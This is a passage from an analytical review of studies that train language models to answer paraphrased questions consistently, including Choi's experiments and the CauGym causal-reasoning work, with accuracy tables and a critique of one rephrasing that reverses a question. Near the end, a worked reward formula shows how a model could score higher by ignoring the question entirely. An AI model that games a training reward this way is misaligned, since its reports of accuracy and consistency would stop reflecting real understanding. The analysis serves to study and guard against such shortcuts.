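Choi concludes that training brought small models close to the consistency of much larger ones, but in general knowledge it closed only 25% to 43% of the gap to the larger model. In maths, Qwen3 4B beat its 30B relative after training, but it had already done so before.

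Llama's gains are probably overstated as well. Choi chose the questions because Llama answered them inconsistently, so regression to the mean would make Llama look steadier on them after almost any change. Choi did not use Mistral or Qwen to select the questions, and their gains on general knowledge were less than half of Llama's.

The experiment also changed both the training and the prompt. The trained models received an instruction to restate the question, while the untrained models received an ordinary prompt, so some of the gain may come from the prompt alone. Testing the untrained models with the same instruction would settle this.

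The format gives the model little chance to perform the intended check. On general-knowledge questions, it writes a paraphrase, then its answer, then its reasoning. It never writes a separate answer to the paraphrase to compare with the first. Because the same two models wrote the paraphrases for training and testing, the results don't show whether the benefit extends to other styles of rewording.

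### Training on causal calculations

*Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (February 2026) describes how researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory trained models to calculate causal effects and only afterwards tested them on reworded questions. Their data set, CauGym, has questions about seven quantities. In the table, the cause is a drug, the outcome is recovery, and the drug works partly by lowering blood pressure. The last two columns give the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (2025), a model with 14 billion parameters, after a short introductory round of training and after GRPO, the most successful full method.

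| Quantity | What it measures | Introductory | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average treatment effect | The difference between everyone taking the drug and nobody taking it | 63.4% | 99.0% |
| Controlled direct effect | The same difference with blood pressure fixed at one level | 55.0% | 99.4% |
| Effect of treatment on the treated | The difference the drug made to those who took it | 15.6% | 90.0% |
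| Natural direct effect | The drug's effect if blood pressure stayed as it would be without the drug | 29.4% | 94.0% |
| Natural indirect effect | The effect of changing only blood pressure, as the drug would | 43.4% | 93.0% |
| Probability of necessity | The chance that those who took it and recovered would not have recovered without it | 78.8% | 92.8% |
| Probability of sufficiency | The chance that those who neither took it nor recovered would have recovered with it | 71.4% | 86.6% |

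The researchers compared five training methods:

- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains the model to imitate worked solutions.
- **DPO and KTO** use a stored collection of good and bad solutions, in pairs for DPO and labelled one by one for KTO.
- **PPO and GRPO** have the model write its own solutions and reward correct final answers. GRPO compares each attempt with the average for several attempts at the same question, while PPO uses a second network to estimate the reward to expect.

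The original questions came from an existing test called CaLM, and DeepSeek-R1 (2025) rewrote them to make the rephrased set. In a second set, it also removed the instruction naming the quantity to calculate. Other sets required the model to adjust for a common cause, added two irrelevant facts, or left out two necessary ones. For the first two altered sets, the table gives one average for DPO and KTO and another for PPO and GRPO, marked with asterisks.

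| Training | Original | Rephrased | No instruction | Common cause | Extra facts | Missing facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory only | 51.0% | 47.0% | 33.9% | 39.2% | 50.1% | 51.9% |
| SFT | 70.2% | 62.2% | 39.5% | 53.9% | 66.3% | 54.4% |
| DPO | 52.4% | 48.9%* | 30.9%* | 39.0% | 48.3% | 55.3% |
| KTO | 57.4% | 48.9%* | 30.9%* | 38.2% | 51.3% | 56.6% |
| PPO | 92.1% | 85.7%* | 89.6%* | 80.8% | 88.9% | 78.2% |
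| GRPO | 93.5% | 85.7%* | 89.6%* | 86.5% | 92.0% | 86.5% |

Among the remedies here, CauGym offers the best evidence that training can improve accuracy on a kind of rewording it did not include. The training questions all came from fixed templates, yet PPO and GRPO clearly raised accuracy on reworded questions. But the models also became more dependent on the original wording. Rephrasing lowered the accuracy of the five trained versions by an average of 6.8 points, compared with 4.0 for the model with introductory training only.

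The pattern is clearer in four other models, which the researchers tested with and without training. Each cell shows accuracy on the original questions, then on the rephrased ones.

| Model | Untrained | DPO | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (2025) | 15.4 → 23.4% | 37.3 → 29.5% | 49.3 → 39.0% | 58.5 → 50.1% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B (2025) | 21.3 → 25.6% | 35.7 → 31.9% | 56.0 → 49.0% | 86.1 → 81.1% |
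| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (2025) | 29.6 → 35.9% | 58.3 → 56.7% | 72.7 → 70.5% | 91.6 → 83.5% |
| Mistral-7B (2023) | 15.1 → 16.3% | 6.7 → 4.8% | 41.1 → 37.4% | 51.1 → 47.9% |

All four models did better on the rephrased questions than on the original templates before training, but worse after every kind of training. Between 62% and 88% of the improvement from GRPO carried over to the new wording, and the rest depended on the templates' wording. The researchers call these models "robust to paraphrasing", which is fair for most of the gain.

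Training on more varied questions seems to help models withstand rewording. CauGym gives some variables real names with realistic relations, some real names with random relations, and others invented four-letter names. When trained with GRPO on only real names, the 14B model scored 89.1% on the original questions but 76.0% on the rephrased ones. But this version may have been trained on fewer questions, which could also have made it less robust.

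The results without the instruction separate the methods more sharply. SFT lost 30.7 points, while PPO and GRPO lost an average of 3.2. In the researchers' error analysis, the SFT model picked the wrong quantity to calculate in only about 1% of cases. In about a third of cases, it failed to identify which other variables to adjust for, and in another 15% it produced something erratic, such as repeating itself. Imitating solutions seems to have taught it a procedure that broke down when the question looked unfamiliar.

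CauGym's comparisons with larger models should be read more cautiously. DeepSeek-R1 scored 57.0% on the original questions and OpenAI's o3 (2025) scored 55.4%, both far below the trained 14B model's score. But the test accepts only exact answers, usually a number to four decimal places and a "yes" or "no", and the 14B model was trained on questions of the same form. Qwen3-235B (2025) scored zero on four of the seven quantities, which looks more like trouble with the format than a complete inability to reason about causes.

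### A rephrasing that reversed the question

The researchers state that DeepSeek-R1's rephrasings preserved the meaning, the probabilities and the solution steps. They don't mention any check of this by people or another model when they describe the rephrased set. The example they print has two serious faults.

It concerns an artificial world in which traffic congestion affects something called "appearance". When congestion is low, appearance is high with a probability of 0.4358. When congestion is high, the probability is only 0.0511. The original question is about the cases with low congestion, and asks whether appearance would have been *more* likely to be high if congestion had been high. It would have been much less likely, so the answer should be no. The answer key has "Yes", because it subtracts the second probability from the first,

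$$0.4358 - 0.0511 = 0.3847$$

and counts any positive result as a yes. DeepSeek-R1's version asks whether the probability would be *reduced*, and for that question "Yes" is correct. A model can get full marks on this pair only by giving the same answer to two opposite questions.

All the questions about the effect of treatment on the treated share this template. If the answer key follows the same rule for all of them, GRPO's improvement from 15.6% to 90.0% on these questions partly reflects learning to answer against their plain meaning. That would also help explain why strong untrained models did badly on them. o3 scored 84% on average treatment effects but 30% on these questions, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 74% and 22%.

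The printed rephrasing also leaves out the statement that congestion affects appearance, even though it describes a world with no relations except those it lists. The corresponding example without the instruction keeps that statement. This omission might explain why PPO and GRPO did better without the instruction (89.6%) than on the rephrased set (85.7%), although both sets contain reworded questions. If many rephrasings have such faults, rewording itself lowers accuracy less than the scores suggest, but one example can't show how common the faults are.

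DeepSeek-R1 gained 8.2 points on its own rephrasings. It may have corrected some questions while rewriting them, or written them in a style it handles better. The three models trained on its output gained more from the rephrasing than Mistral-7B did, which fits the second explanation.

### When sameness goes too far

The congestion example shows how a model could be rewarded for stability when its answer should change. Training on paraphrases carries a similar risk, even if every paraphrase is accurate. "What was the cause of this?" and "What brought this about?" have the same answer, although they share only two words. Changing one word of the first question gives "What was the effect of this?", which needs a different answer. A model trained only on pairs with the same answer might learn that the wording of the question hardly matters.

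Whether it does so depends on what ignoring the question would cost. Suppose training rewards

$$\text{accuracy} - \lambda \times \text{flip rate}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much consistency counts. One model reads the question, gets 92% right and changes 10% of its answers after a paraphrase. Another ignores the question, gets 88% right and never changes an answer. The second earns the higher reward whenever $0.1\lambda$ is greater than 0.04, so $\lambda$ only has to exceed 0.4.

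DeBERTa-large (2020) has similar accuracies on COPA with the question visible and hidden. If the training set instead included questions about both the cause and the effect of every event, ignoring the question would score only 50%, and $\lambda$ would have to exceed 4.2. Questions whose answers change with a small edit therefore protect against the danger, unlike more paraphrases of the same questions.

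RoParQ's training doesn't use such a formula, but the two questions in each pair always have the same answer, and the instructions tell the model to confirm that the answer stays the same. Restating the question can also introduce errors. A model that restates "What did the fire cause?" as "What caused the fire?" will answer the wrong question, perhaps very consistently. Choi didn't test questions whose meaning had changed. The gains in accuracy make it unlikely that the models stopped reading the questions altogether, but the models could still have become worse at noticing one-word changes.

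PQ-decaNLP gives a more encouraging hint. Before training on paraphrases, MQAN sometimes produced German when given a reworded question that called for turning English into SQL, a database language. Apparently it had told this task from translation by whether the request was a question or a command. Its scores on both tasks rose after the training, so learning that many wordings mean the same thing had not stopped it from telling these requests apart. However, German and SQL differ much more than "cause" and "effect" do, and the accompanying text also helped to show which task it was.

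CauGym's set with missing facts comes closest to a sensitivity test, because the correct response changes from a number to a statement that the question lacks a condition. GRPO raised accuracy on this set from 51.9% to 86.5%, so training for correct answers did not stop the model from detecting missing facts. But only this set's prompt told the model what to output if something was missing, and a model that always gave that output would score 100%. To check whether the model was overusing that output, the researchers would need to give the same instruction with complete questions.

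The closest evidence about cause and effect comes from the COPA experiments, in which training on mirrored items made four models from 2018 to 2020 worse at telling a request for a cause from a request for an effect. Mirrored items aren't paraphrases, but training on either doesn't require a model to use the question. Penalising the models for not responding to a swap of cause and effect made them better at telling the two requests apart.
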